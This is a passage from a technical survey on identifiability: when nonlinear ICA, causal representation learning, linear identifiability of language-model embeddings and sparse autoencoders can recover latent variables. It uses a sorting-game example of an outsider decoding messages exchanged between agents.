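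The theorem's prediction held less well with ordinary image operations. Cropping doesn't change what kind of object an image shows, so the encoder should have kept that information. But with small crops, a linear classifier identified the kind of object from the encoder's output only 14% of the time, about chance for the seven kinds in the data. The output predicted background hue almost perfectly. When the researchers added colour distortion to the crops, the classifier's accuracy rose to 100%. The encoder had apparently satisfied the training objective by using an easy shared property and ignored a harder one, although the theorem's ideal encoder would have kept both.

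### Sparse dependence

Independent latent variables can also become identifiable without contexts or second views, if each part of the message depends on only a few of them. Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, state the condition using the Jacobian of the mixing function. This is the matrix of derivatives of each message entry with respect to each latent variable, and it has a zero wherever an entry ignores a variable. Let $F_i$ be the set of latent variables that affect entry $i$. Structural sparsity requires that for every latent variable $k$ there be a set of entries $C_k$ with

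$$\bigcap_{i \in C_k} F_i = \{k\}.$$

In words, variable $k$ is the only one that affects all the entries in the set.

Suppose the objects have colour, size, weight and gloss, and the message has four entries. The first depends on colour and size, the second on size and weight, the third on weight and gloss, and the fourth on gloss and colour. No entry depends on just one property, but the condition holds. Colour, for instance, is the only property that affects both the first and fourth entries.

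The entries of this message have eight dependences on latent variables in total. Darmois's recipe would also produce four independent variables, but the first entry would depend on one of them, the second on two, the third on three and the fourth on all four, for a total of ten. A learner that chooses the solution with fewer dependences therefore rejects the recipe. Zheng and colleagues prove that a learner recovers each latent variable, up to order and a separate invertible function, if it fits the data with no more dependences than the true mixing function has. Choosing the solution with the fewest dependences can also remove the rotation problem for Gaussian variables mixed by a matrix.

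The theorem also needs a technical condition on how the Jacobian varies, which Zheng and colleagues expect to hold almost always. But when three properties are arranged in the same circular way, the true message and Darmois's recipe both have six dependences, so only the technical condition excludes the recipe.

Sparsity can also select the wrong answer. In the message $(c+s,\; c-s)$, each entry depends on both colour and size, so the condition fails. If colour and size are independent standard Gaussians, their sum and difference are also independent. Using the sum and difference as the latent variables explains the message with two dependences instead of four, so a learner that minimises the number of dependences will choose them over colour and size.

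The main theorem requires as many message entries as latent variables, though messages are often longer. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) extends the approach to nonlinear mixtures with more observed than latent variables. A sender would fit these assumptions if it used separate parts of its message for separate small groups of properties. Rewarding the receiver for choosing the right bin does not by itself encourage this, so the outsider would need some other reason to expect it, such as a training penalty. Recent theorems about the hidden states of language-model agents are also based on sparsity.

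### Interventions

Properties of real objects often influence one another. For example, if a factory makes red objects larger, colour partly causes size. Causal representation learning tries to recover the latent variables and the graph of causes and effects between them, using data collected before and after someone changes part of the system.

A hard, or perfect, intervention removes a variable's dependence on its causes. For example, the factory might choose each object's size at random, regardless of colour. A soft intervention changes how the variable depends on its causes without removing that dependence, as when the factory changes how much larger it makes red objects.

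A rival account might replace size with $s' = s + c^2$. Under the usual factory rule, $s'$ looks like another property that depends on colour, and the same is true after any soft intervention. The lottery removes any relation between true size and colour, but $s'$ still depends on colour. The lottery is therefore not a perfect intervention on any variable in the rival account, so the outsider can reject that account.

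*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) proves that two latent variables can be recovered from three data sets, one without any intervention and one for each variable with a perfect intervention on it. The outsider doesn't have to know which variable each intervention changed. For larger systems with an unrestricted mixing function, Yao and colleagues report that existing results typically assume two sufficiently different perfect interventions on every variable, which means 20 interventions for ten variables. With one soft intervention per variable, the full graph is not identifiable without further assumptions.

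Some results also assume that the outsider knows which interventions changed the same variable. This assumption is stronger than it appears. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for interventions on single variables, knowing which interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets, apart from their order.

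In *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions*, Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024) allow each intervention to change several unknown variables at once, but require the mixing function to be linear. With enough varied hard interventions, they recover the latent variables and graph as fully as the best earlier results. With soft ones, each recovered variable may still be mixed with its direct and indirect causes.

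Ng and colleagues allow soft interventions on several unknown variables and an unrestricted smooth, invertible mixing function. In their main theorem, each latent variable must equal a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. This makes the direction of causation visible in the log density. If size equals $m(c)$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the log density contains the term

$$-\frac{\big(s - m(c)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

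Its second derivative with respect to size is constant, but its second derivative with respect to colour generally depends on both colour and size, unless $m$ is a straight line. The theorem shows that comparing such derivatives across many data sets identifies the whole graph, whereas an earlier result for similarly general interventions could not determine all the directions.

The theorem needs more data sets than the results for perfect interventions. For colour and size, counting the terms in its conditions gives eight data sets, compared with three. It also leaves some mixing, since the recovered variable for an effect can include a direct cause if that cause also directly affects everything the effect influences. Colour meets this requirement trivially because size influences nothing in this example. The outsider would recover colour unmixed and learn that it causes size, but might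 get $s + c^2$ instead of size.

An outsider who controls what the sender sees can intervene, for example by repainting objects at random. The outsider also knows which property changed, information that the theorems about unknown intervention targets don't use. With a language model, the outsider could edit the prompt, but changing one word may alter several properties at once.

The table compares the main guarantees, where $n$ is the number of latent variables.

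| Added information | Main requirements | What the learner recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts (Hyvärinen and colleagues) | Independence within each context; $2n+1$ sufficiently varied contexts | Each variable, up to order and its own invertible function |
| Contexts (Khemakhem and colleagues) | Exponential family with $k$ functions; $nk+1$ contexts | Fixed functions of the variables up to a matrix, which often reduces to a reordering |
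| Second view (Gresele and colleagues) | Independent variables; separate, sufficiently varied noise in one view | Each variable, up to order and its own invertible function |
| Shared content (von Kügelgen and colleagues) | Unchanged content; every style variable sometimes changes | The content as a block |
| Sparse dependence (Zheng and colleagues) | Independent variables; structural sparsity | Each variable, up to order and its own invertible function |
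| Soft interventions (Ng and colleagues) | Additive Gaussian noise in the latent variables; many varied data sets | The causal graph, and each variable mixed with some of its direct causes |

### When an assumption fails

All the theorems in the table assume that observations preserve the latent variables, apart from any noise the model allows. A sender trained only to put objects into four bins need not preserve exact colours and sizes. If its message encodes only "large", no tray number or second view will recover the width in centimetres. The outsider can redefine the latent variables as whatever the message preserves, but must then recheck the other assumptions for the new variables.

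The independence assumption may also be false. If red objects tend to be large within every tray, a learner required to return variables that are independent within trays can't recover the true colour and size. The outsider can partly check the model by training on some trays, then testing whether the recovered variables are independent in a tray not used for training. If they aren't, something is wrong with the model or its training. Data from a single tray don't allow this check, because Darmois's recipe always produces independent variables from them.

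### Recovery from finite data

The proof for contexts uses the exact derivatives of exact densities, which can't be obtained from a finite sample. Lyu and Fu gave the first analysis of this method for a finite number of samples, $N$. They bounded the expected squared size of the cross-derivatives $\partial^2 v_i / \partial y_j \partial y_k$, which would all be zero after perfect recovery. One part of the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-1/4}$, so halving that part takes about 16 times as much data. Another part comes from the network's limited flexibility, and more data doesn't remove it.

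A larger network reduces that error but needs more data to train well. In Lyu and Fu's simulation with two latent variables and five contexts, recovery improved as layer width increased from 4 to 64 units, then declined as it increased further to 512.

Cross-derivatives can be small even when the learner hasn't separated the variables, although Lyu and Fu treat small cross-derivatives as a measure of success. If $z_1 = y_1 + y_2$ and $z_2 = y_1 - y_2$, every cross-derivative is zero but the variables are still mixed. The proof for unlimited data excludes this case by showing that the products of slopes are also zero. These products are unknowns in the same system of equations Lyu and Fu analyse, so a similar argument could probably bound them, but their theorem doesn't state such a bound.

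Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, gives a much more favourable rate. If $\epsilon$ is the amount by which the average correlation between recovered and true variables falls short of 1, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, the required number of samples is

$$N = \Theta\!\left(\frac{n + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2 \Delta}\right).$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means the two sides grow at the same rate. The quantity $\Delta$ is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the latent distributions of any two contexts. Under this formula, halving the error takes four times as much data.

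The formula requires only that $\Delta > 0$, which is weaker than the variability condition. Gaussian variables that differ between trays only in their averages meet this requirement, yet Khemakhem and colleagues proved that they remain mixed even with unlimited data. Jiang assumes that a positive $\Delta$ makes the training loss rise in every direction away from the true solution, but in this example the learner can rotate the variables and adjust their averages without changing how well it fits the data.

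Jiang's own experiments do not support the predicted rate either. Going from 500 to 10,000 samples should have reduced the error by 78%, but the fitted trend in the most favourable of nine training set-ups was a reduction of about 0.4%. The paper also reports that 5,000 samples were enough to reduce the error to 0.10 with ten latent variables, but another experiment with the same number of samples, variables and context diversity had errors between 0.53 and 0.65.

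Training may cause part of the difficulty. When Jiang started the network near the true solution, the error fell from 0.576 to 0.513 over the same range of sample sizes. That is still a large error, and an outsider decoding real messages could not start there without knowing the true solution.

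## Do networks trained on the same task end up with the same representation?

Decoding can sometimes work without recovering the true latent variables. A method for reading the hidden states of one language model will work on a second model only if the two represent texts in the same way, whether or not either representation matches the world.

If two language models of the same width assign the same probability to every next word, then under a mild condition their last-layer hidden states differ only by an invertible matrix. This guarantee weakens when the predictions are only nearly the same, and even when it holds, the matrix obscures much of the information that would be useful for decoding.

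### What identical predictions determine

A language model reads a text $x$ and assigns a probability to each token $y$, a word or piece of a word that might come next. The final step of the calculation usually has the form

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the activation at the last layer, a list of $d$ numbers called the embedding of the text. The vector $g(y)$, called the unembedding, depends only on the token. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* shows that GPT-2, GPT-3 and many image classifiers fit this form. The receiver in the sorting game also fits this form if it scores each of the four bins with a dot product.

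Dividing the probabilities of two tokens removes the sum. With a fixed reference token $y_0$,

$$\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x)\cdot g_0(y), \qquad g_0(y) = g(y) - g(y_0).$$

Now let a second model, with functions $f'$ and $g'$, give the same probabilities for every text and token. Then $f(x)\cdot g_0(y) = f'(x)\cdot g'_0(y)$ always holds. Choose $d$ tokens, write their vectors $g_0(y)$ as the columns of a matrix $L$, and do the same for the second model to get $L'$. This gives

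$$L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f(x) = A f'(x) \quad\text{with}\quad A = (L^\top)^{-1} L'^\top.$$

The matrix $A$ depends only on the token vectors, so it is the same for every text. The token vectors are multiplied by the inverse transpose of $A$, which keeps every dot product the same.

The argument works only if $L$ and $A$ are invertible, which the diversity condition ensures. In Marconato and colleagues' version, a model is diverse if its embeddings and its token differences $g_0(y)$ each span the whole $d$-dimensional space. The token differences then give an invertible $L$. $A$ must also be invertible, because a matrix of lower rank could not produce embeddings that span the space.

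Diversity requires at least $d+1$ tokens. The sorting game's four bins therefore meet this minimum for an activation with up to three numbers. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 numbers in each embedding and about 50,000 tokens, well above the 769 required.

### A change that predictions cannot reveal

A small example shows how much freedom the matrix leaves. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

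and build a second model by replacing every embedding $f$ with $Af$ and every token vector $g$ with $(A^{-1})^\top g$. The embedding $(1, 0)$ becomes $(2, 0)$, and the token vector $(3, 1)$ becomes $(1.5, -0.5)$. Their dot product was 3 and is still 3. The embedding $(0, 1)$ becomes $(1, 1)$, and its dot product with the same token vector stays at 1.

The two embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0 in the old model and have one of 0.71 in the new model, even though the two models behave identically. Researchers often use cosine similarity to judge whether a model represents two texts as similar in meaning, but this example shows that it can be unreliable. Lengths and individual coordinates are no more reliable, since the first coordinate of the new embedding is twice the old first coordinate plus the old second coordinate.

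If a linear probe reads a property from one model as $w \cdot f(x)$, then $(A^\top w)\cdot f'(x)$ gives the same values from the other. The predictions therefore determine whether a linear probe can read a property, but the direction it uses is specific to the model. Converting a probe from one model to the other requires $A$, which could be determined by running $d$ suitable texts through both models.

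In practice, networks move towards this linear relation. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* measured it with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of two representations that correlate best and scores a perfect linear relation as 1. In a simulation with 18 classes and two-dimensional embeddings, two networks with different starting weights scored close to 1 after about 4,000 training steps. In networks trained to match the two halves of an image, the score rose with more data and with wider layers.

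The same paper compared four released versions of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers were more closely related across models than any of the three earlier layers tested. This is what the theorem would lead us to expect, although it doesn't strictly apply because the four models differ in size and in their predictions. The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers, so it provides no guarantee for agents that exchange hidden states from the middle of a network.

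### Directions that predictions ignore

Marconato and colleagues showed what can still be identified when diversity fails or two models have embeddings of different lengths. Suppose every embedding has the form $(f_1, f_2, 0)$ and every token difference has the form $(g_1, 0, g_3)$. Their dot product is $f_1 g_1$, so $f_2$ never affects a prediction. It could hold the square of $f_1$, the language of the text or random noise, and the model's predictions would be the same. A model that kept only $f_1$ and $g_1$ would also make the same predictions, with embeddings of one number instead of three.

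To find the part that matters in general, let $P_F$ be the projection onto the space that the embeddings span and $P_G$ the projection onto the space that the token differences span. In the example, with $e_1, e_2, e_3$ as the coordinate directions,

$$P_F = e_1e_1^\top + e_2e_2^\top, \qquad P_G = e_1e_1^\top + e_3e_3^\top, \qquad P_F P_G = e_1e_1^\top.$$

(The paper uses the same example but misprints $e_1e_1^\top$ as $e_2e_2^\top$ in the second projection.) The product $P_FP_G$ determines which embedding directions (the space $\mathcal{M}$) and token directions (the space $\mathcal{N}$) contribute to the dot products. In this example, both spaces are the first axis.

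By the theorem, two models of any dimensions give the same predictions if and only if, within these spaces, invertible linear maps relate their embeddings and their token vectors while preserving the dot products. The parts outside these spaces are unconstrained and can differ nonlinearly between the models.

This freedom matters if one agent sends its last-layer state to another. The sender's predictions do not depend on $f_2$, but the receiver gets the whole vector and could learn to use it. An outsider who knew every probability the sender assigns would still know nothing about $f_2$.

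Marconato and colleagues then ask which linear patterns all equivalent models must share. Take a text $s$ followed by a question $q$, such as "Is the text written in English?" A model represents the question linearly if the embedding of text and question together is a linear function of the embedding of the text alone, plus a constant:

$$f(s, q) = B_q f(s) + b_q.$$

If the model is diverse and $f = Af'$, substitution gives

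$$f'(s,q) = A^{-1}B_qA\, f'(s) + A^{-1}b_q,$$

which has the same form. So the pattern holds in every equivalent model of that dimension or in none. Without diversity, the same conclusion holds if the pattern involves only directions in $\mathcal{M}$ and $\mathcal{N}$.

If a question has this property, a linear probe on the embedding of the text alone reproduces the probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model would give after the question. Every equivalent model has such a probe. The probe predicts the model's answer, which could still be wrong about the text.

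Vectors that are parallel in one model may not be fully parallel in an equivalent model. In many models, the difference between the token vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the one for "lucky" and "luckiest", so in every context the log odds of the first pair are a fixed multiple of the log odds of the second. Equivalent models assign the same probabilities and must therefore share this relationship, but it requires the vectors to be parallel only within $\mathcal{N}$. Researchers nonetheless see parallel lines when they plot whole vectors. Marconato and colleagues suggest that such models may happen to be diverse, or that training tends to produce models with little distortion in the free directions.

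### When predictions are only nearly the same

No two separately trained models give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models' predictions can be nearly equal, as measured by the usual Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, without their embeddings being nearly linearly related.

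The reason is that the proof of linear identifiability uses the log-probabilities of all tokens, including very unlikely ones, while the KL divergence weights each token by its probability. Suppose one model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9999, "dog" 0.000099 and "chair" 0.000001, and a second model swaps the last two figures. The KL divergence between the models is only 0.00045, but the log ratio of "dog" to "chair" is 4.6 in the first model and −4.6 in the second, and these log ratios determine the embeddings.

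Nielsen and colleagues turned this into a general construction. The embeddings of a model form clusters, each pointing roughly towards the vector of its most likely token. A second model assigns the same vectors to different tokens, and each cluster moves with its token. Both models still give the highest probability to the same token for every input, but different clusters are now neighbours, and no matrix can undo the rearrangement. As the token vectors get longer, both models put more probability on that token and their predictions converge. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the embeddings never exceeded 0.001.

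Two classifiers can therefore both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss without having similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues saw a milder version of the rearrangement in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, and a canonical correlation of 0.55. But their KL divergence was about 1.1, so they made quite different predictions on individual images. The example shows that equal performance doesn't guarantee similar embeddings, but it isn't a real-world case of nearly equal predictions.

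A stricter measure of closeness does guarantee similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance that compares rescaled log-probabilities and gives unlikely outputs the same weight as likely ones. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, then a measure of dissimilarity between the representations, which is 0 for a perfect match, is at most $2d\epsilon$, where $d$ is the embedding dimension. The bound is informative only when it is below 1, which requires an $\epsilon$ below 0.25 for two-dimensional embeddings and below about 0.00065 for the 768-dimensional embeddings of the smallest GPT-2. The CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for the bound to apply.

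Wider networks seem to learn more similar representations even outside the range of the bound, though the theorem doesn't explain why. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks of five widths, from 16 to 256 units, on a simple classification task, with 20 random seeds for each width. The wider networks were closer to one another on the new distance and had more similar representations.

### Can sparsity remove the matrix?

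Even in the best case, a decoder is left with an unknown matrix, which can mix colour with size. One popular idea for separating them is that each activation is a sum of a few directions, one for each concept present, drawn from a much larger stock. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for such a description. It takes an activation $h$ with $d$ numbers and computes

$$z = E(h), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + b.$$

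The encoder $E$ produces a code $z$ that is much longer than $h$ but has few nonzero entries. The columns of the dictionary matrix $D$ are the candidate concept directions, and $b$ is a constant. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible while keeping $z$ sparse, either by penalizing large codes or by keeping only the $k$ largest entries (TopK). Researchers call each column, together with its entry in $z$, a feature.

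In identifiability terms, $z$ holds the latent variables and $D$ is a linear mixing function. Sparsity replaces independence as the assumption that might make recovery possible.

If an SAE works, a decoder that uses its codes also doesn't need the matrix relating one model's activations to another's. Suppose $h = Dz$ in one model, and a second model has the activation $h' = Ah$. Then $h' = (AD)z$, so the same code describes both activations, with a different dictionary. This holds only if the reconstruction is exact. An SAE that leaves some error minimises the squared length of that error, and $A$ changes lengths, so the best code for one model may not be the best for the other.

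Whether sparse codes are unique depends on the dictionary. Take three features in a plane, with directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. If only one feature is active at a time, all activations lie on three lines through the origin, and an outsider can recover the directions from them. If two can be active at once, the activation $(2,1)$ could be twice the first feature plus the second, or the first plus the third, and both codes are exact and equally sparse.

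Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, state a condition that excludes such ties: if at most $s$ features are active at once, the spark of the dictionary must exceed $2s$. The spark is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent, which is 3 in the example. Suppose $Dz = Dz'$ for two permitted codes. Then $D(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ has at most $2s$ nonzero entries. Any set of fewer columns than the spark is linearly independent, so $z = z'$.

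That argument assumes a known dictionary. Squires and Ravikumar also show that the dictionary itself is identifiable, up to the order and scale of its columns, if the spark exceeds $2s$ and the codes cover every combination of $s$ features. Each combination fills an $s$-dimensional subspace, and the individual directions can be identified from where these subspaces intersect. Their proof extends Xi and Bloem-Reddy's result on which ambiguities remain.

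Requiring every combination of features is unrealistic. A modest SAE with 4,096 features, 40 of them active at a time, has more than $10^{96}$ possible combinations, and many concepts never occur together in real text. Other concepts always occur together, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate such features. If every red object in the sorting game is large, an SAE can use one feature for "red and large" where two would be more faithful, and the sparsity objective favors using one.

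Ordinary SAEs also don't enforce a minimum spark. Squires and Ravikumar note that these SAEs therefore lack this guarantee, although one can check a trained dictionary's spark.

### Features that change with the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how repeatable SAE features are. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations from one language model, in the same order, and varied only the SAEs' random starting weights. Any disagreement therefore came from the SAEs themselves and not from a matrix relating the representations of two language models.

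Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair the features of two SAEs so that the pairs were as similar as possible. Each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, so they did the pairing once with each. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each for the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

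The features that weren't shared were often meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activity well, but the most similar feature in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Someone who examined only the first SAE couldn't have known that the second lacked this feature, so the fact that a feature is interpretable is no evidence that another run would find it.

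How much SAEs disagree depends on how they are trained. SAEs with a penalty on large codes were more stable than TopK ones, and earlier studies of penalized SAEs with fewer features had found more than 90% agreement on GPT-2. Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the training loss. Their experiment can't distinguish this from a true failure of identifiability, in which even perfect training would leave several equally good dictionaries.

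More training data makes SAE features more stable, but stable features require far more data than good reconstruction does. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference did, but only 2% of their features closely matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

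Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on a fixed fraction of the data converge to the same features as SAEs trained on all of it. But the proof assumes that all the best solutions share one set of features, which is the claim in doubt.

### Making dictionaries repeatable

Two projects from 2026 tried to change SAEs so that separate runs agree. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) first proves that, for some dictionaries, any encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features on some inputs, much as the activation $(2,1)$ had two codes. A stable dictionary is therefore not enough to make runs agree, and studies that compare only dictionaries can overstate how similarly two SAEs encode a given activation.

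Their positive theorem replaces the spark with a condition that one can estimate from data. For some small $\delta$, the dictionary must satisfy

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

whenever the active features of $z$ come from two codes that actually occur. The left side keeps different codes from producing the same or nearly the same activation. The features must also occur in sufficiently varied company. For any two features, for example, there must be some chance that two random activations have only the first in common. This is a condition on about 8.4 million pairs when there are 4,096 features, which is far milder than one on $10^{96}$ combinations. Under these and some technical conditions, two SAEs with low reconstruction error have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign, and the differences vanish as the error goes to zero.

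Nelson and colleagues then modified a TopK SAE in three steps. They allowed negative entries in the code, added a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards the condition above, and replaced the single-step encoder with one that refines the code five times. The table gives agreement between runs with different seeds, first on artificial data that are sparse sums of random directions and then on activations from Pythia-160M. Dictionary agreement is the average cosine similarity of matched features. Code agreement is the share of features active in either run that are active in both.

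| SAE | Artificial data: dictionary | Artificial data: codes | Pythia-160M: dictionary | Pythia-160M: codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative entries | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The full method is almost perfect on the artificial data, but on the language model, Pythia-160M, its separate runs agree less than those of the plain TopK version, even though it had the lowest reconstruction error of the four methods (0.148, against 0.166 for TopK). Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to difficulties in training. An error of 0.148 is also far from the limit in which the theorem guarantees a match, and real activations may not be sparse sums of fixed directions.

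Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, traced part of the problem to the encoder. On artificial data, they kept a trained dictionary fixed and solved for the best code for each activation separately, instead of using the encoder's output. In one typical case, the correlation with the true codes rose from 0.833 to 0.975. Because encoder errors feed back into the dictionary during training, their method drops the encoder and solves for every code individually throughout training, which takes more computation.

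The method recovered the true dictionary and codes almost perfectly in 16 artificial settings. On activations from two image models and two small language models, different seeds gave dictionaries with an average similarity of 0.84 and codes with an average correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of six SAE methods, and 1.9% and 13.3% above the strongest of the six on each measure, respectively.

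In some settings, agreement between seeds is a useful proxy for recovery of the true dictionary and codes. Across the artificial data sets of Choi and colleagues, it correlated with dictionary recovery at 0.90 and with code recovery at 0.99. But those data were designed to satisfy the sparse linear model, and agreement can be misleading. On Pythia-160M, removing the method's penalty on near-identical features raised dictionary agreement from 0.81 to 0.84, even though about a quarter of the resulting features were duplicates.

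Different methods can also divide the same activations into different features. In an image model, an ordinary SAE had one feature for beer bottles, while the method of Choi and colleagues had five, for details such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in a glass. When they enlarged the dictionary, the ordinary SAE kept nearly the same feature for golden retrievers, while their method split it into six, including ones for fur, tails and puppies. A decoder couldn't learn which division the network uses, if it uses either, by repeating either method.

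### Concepts that are not single directions

Some of the disagreement may come from looking for the wrong kind of object. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that many concepts lie along curves or surfaces. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations for the days of the week form a loop, and those for temperatures and ages also vary smoothly. These shapes affect the model's behaviour. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" cluster to the centre of the "Thursday" cluster, the model's output probabilities also changed gradually.

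An SAE can describe a loop in several ways. Suppose the loop is a circle in a plane and codes may be negative. Two features at right angles can reconstruct every point on the circle, and so can the same two features after any rotation within the plane. Almost every point needs both features whatever the rotation, so sparsity doesn't favour one angle over another. This is the same rotational ambiguity as in factor analysis, but confined to the plane. The SAE can also use many features, each active on a short stretch of the circle, with the boundaries between stretches almost anywhere. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs tend to mix the two strategies.

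On this account, two runs may learn the same plane even if every feature differs, which would be a form of block identifiability. In support, Ghosh and colleagues cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the features that vary between seeds cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that recur across seeds.

A decoder would then do better to look for groups of features than to name them one by one. Bhalla and colleagues tried this on artificial data made from known curves and surfaces. Without using any labels, they grouped features by which tended to be active together and which tended to exclude each other, and the groups matched the true shapes.

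## What can a decoder recover when some ambiguity remains?

Even under favourable assumptions, a decoder usually recovers a set of equivalent accounts, in which the latent variables may be reordered, nonlinearly distorted or mixed by an unknown matrix. It can still reliably answer questions whose answer is the same in every account.

### Why equivalent models limit every decoder

Suppose an outsider sees unlimited messages from the four-symbol sorting game, but no objects. In world A, the symbol k stands for red and small, and n for blue and large. In world B, the two are swapped. The four kinds of object are equally common, so both worlds produce the same messages at the same rates. The limit follows in three steps:

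1. A decoder that uses only the messages gives the same answer in both worlds.
2. The correct meaning of k differs between the worlds, so the decoder is wrong in at least one of them.
3. A decoder can therefore guarantee a correct answer only if that answer is the same in every world that could have produced the messages.

Guessing at random doesn't help, because the decoder still gives each answer with the same probability in every world. Its chances of being right in two worlds that disagree therefore add up to at most 1. The symbol k has four possible meanings, so in the worst case the decoder is right about k at most a quarter of the time, and about the whole code at most 1 time in 24.

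The third step matches Xi and Bloem-Reddy's condition for a safe task, which is that $t(\theta, x) = t(\theta', x)$ for all equivalent models $\theta$ and $\theta'$, where $t$ is the task's answer and $x$ is the data. Their condition covers tasks carried out with a fitted model, but the three steps apply to any decoder, including one that never fits a model.

A larger network can't remove this limit because identifiability is a property of the probabilistic model, not of the estimation method, as Hyvärinen and colleagues stress in their survey. A decoder that uses strong assumptions about what senders usually mention might guess correctly more often. But those assumptions are outside information, and the decoder's accuracy depends on whether they are true.

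### Which questions keep their answers

The table applies the third step to the sorting game.

| Remaining ambiguity | Question with a guaranteed answer | Question without one |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map | Do two messages describe identical objects? | Do colour and size vary independently? |
| An invertible matrix | Is one object exactly halfway between two others? | Do two objects differ only in colour? |
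| Blocks | Do two objects match in one group of properties? | Is that group colour or size? |
| Reordering and a separate invertible function for each variable | Do the two factors vary together? | Which factor is colour? |
| Reordering and separate rescaling | Is one gap in a factor twice as large as another gap in it? | Which of two objects is larger? |
| Permutation of symbols | How common is the bin behind each symbol? | Which bin is it? |

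Xi and Bloem-Reddy give the example of independence, which remains when each variable is transformed separately. Researchers can therefore use independence tests on recovered variables to work out which of two observed quantities causes the other.

Researchers often demonstrate disentanglement by adding a fixed amount to one recovered variable and looking at how the generated observation changes. This demonstration is less robust, because equivalent models generally disagree about the result, as Xi and Bloem-Reddy show. Suppose one lab recovers an object's width in centimeters, $s$, and another recovers $s^3$. Both start from a message about an object 1 cm wide and add 1 to their variable. The first lab's edited message describes an object 2 cm wide, while the second lab's describes one about 1.26 cm wide, since $1.26^3 \approx 2$.

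Some distances can be recovered even when the latent variables are known only up to an arbitrary invertible map. Straight-line distances between latent variables generally depend on the account, but equivalent accounts all produce the same surface of possible observations. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* proves that the length of the shortest path along this surface is identifiable, as are angles and volumes. The paper also compares 30 models trained from different random seeds, using the distances between the same 100 pairs of images. Path lengths varied less between models than straight-line distances did, for both handwritten digits and photographs of faces.

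However, the outsider learns from these distances how differently the sender describes two objects, which may not match how different the objects are. If the sender writes $(c, 10s)$, a one-unit difference in size moves the message ten times as far as a one-unit difference in colour. If it writes $(10c, s)$, the reverse is true.

The outsider can also recover the pattern of dependence between the message and the latent variables. Suppose one part of a message depends on colour and size, and another on size, weight and gloss. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* proves that a learner biased toward sparse dependencies can separate the variables that both parts depend on from those that only one does. The outsider would recover three groups: colour alone, size alone, and a mixture of weight and gloss. The outsider would also know which groups each part of the message depends on, but not what any group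 is called.

### What anchors buy

Names have to come from anchors, and the number required depends on the remaining ambiguity. The counts for exact labels follow from elementary algebra.

A one-to-one code with $n$ symbols takes $n-1$ labelled symbols. Elimination gives the last one, whereas two unlabelled symbols could still be swapped. If the outsider can't choose which messages to label, some labels will be repeats. With equally common symbols, the expected number of labelled messages is

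$$n\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right),$$

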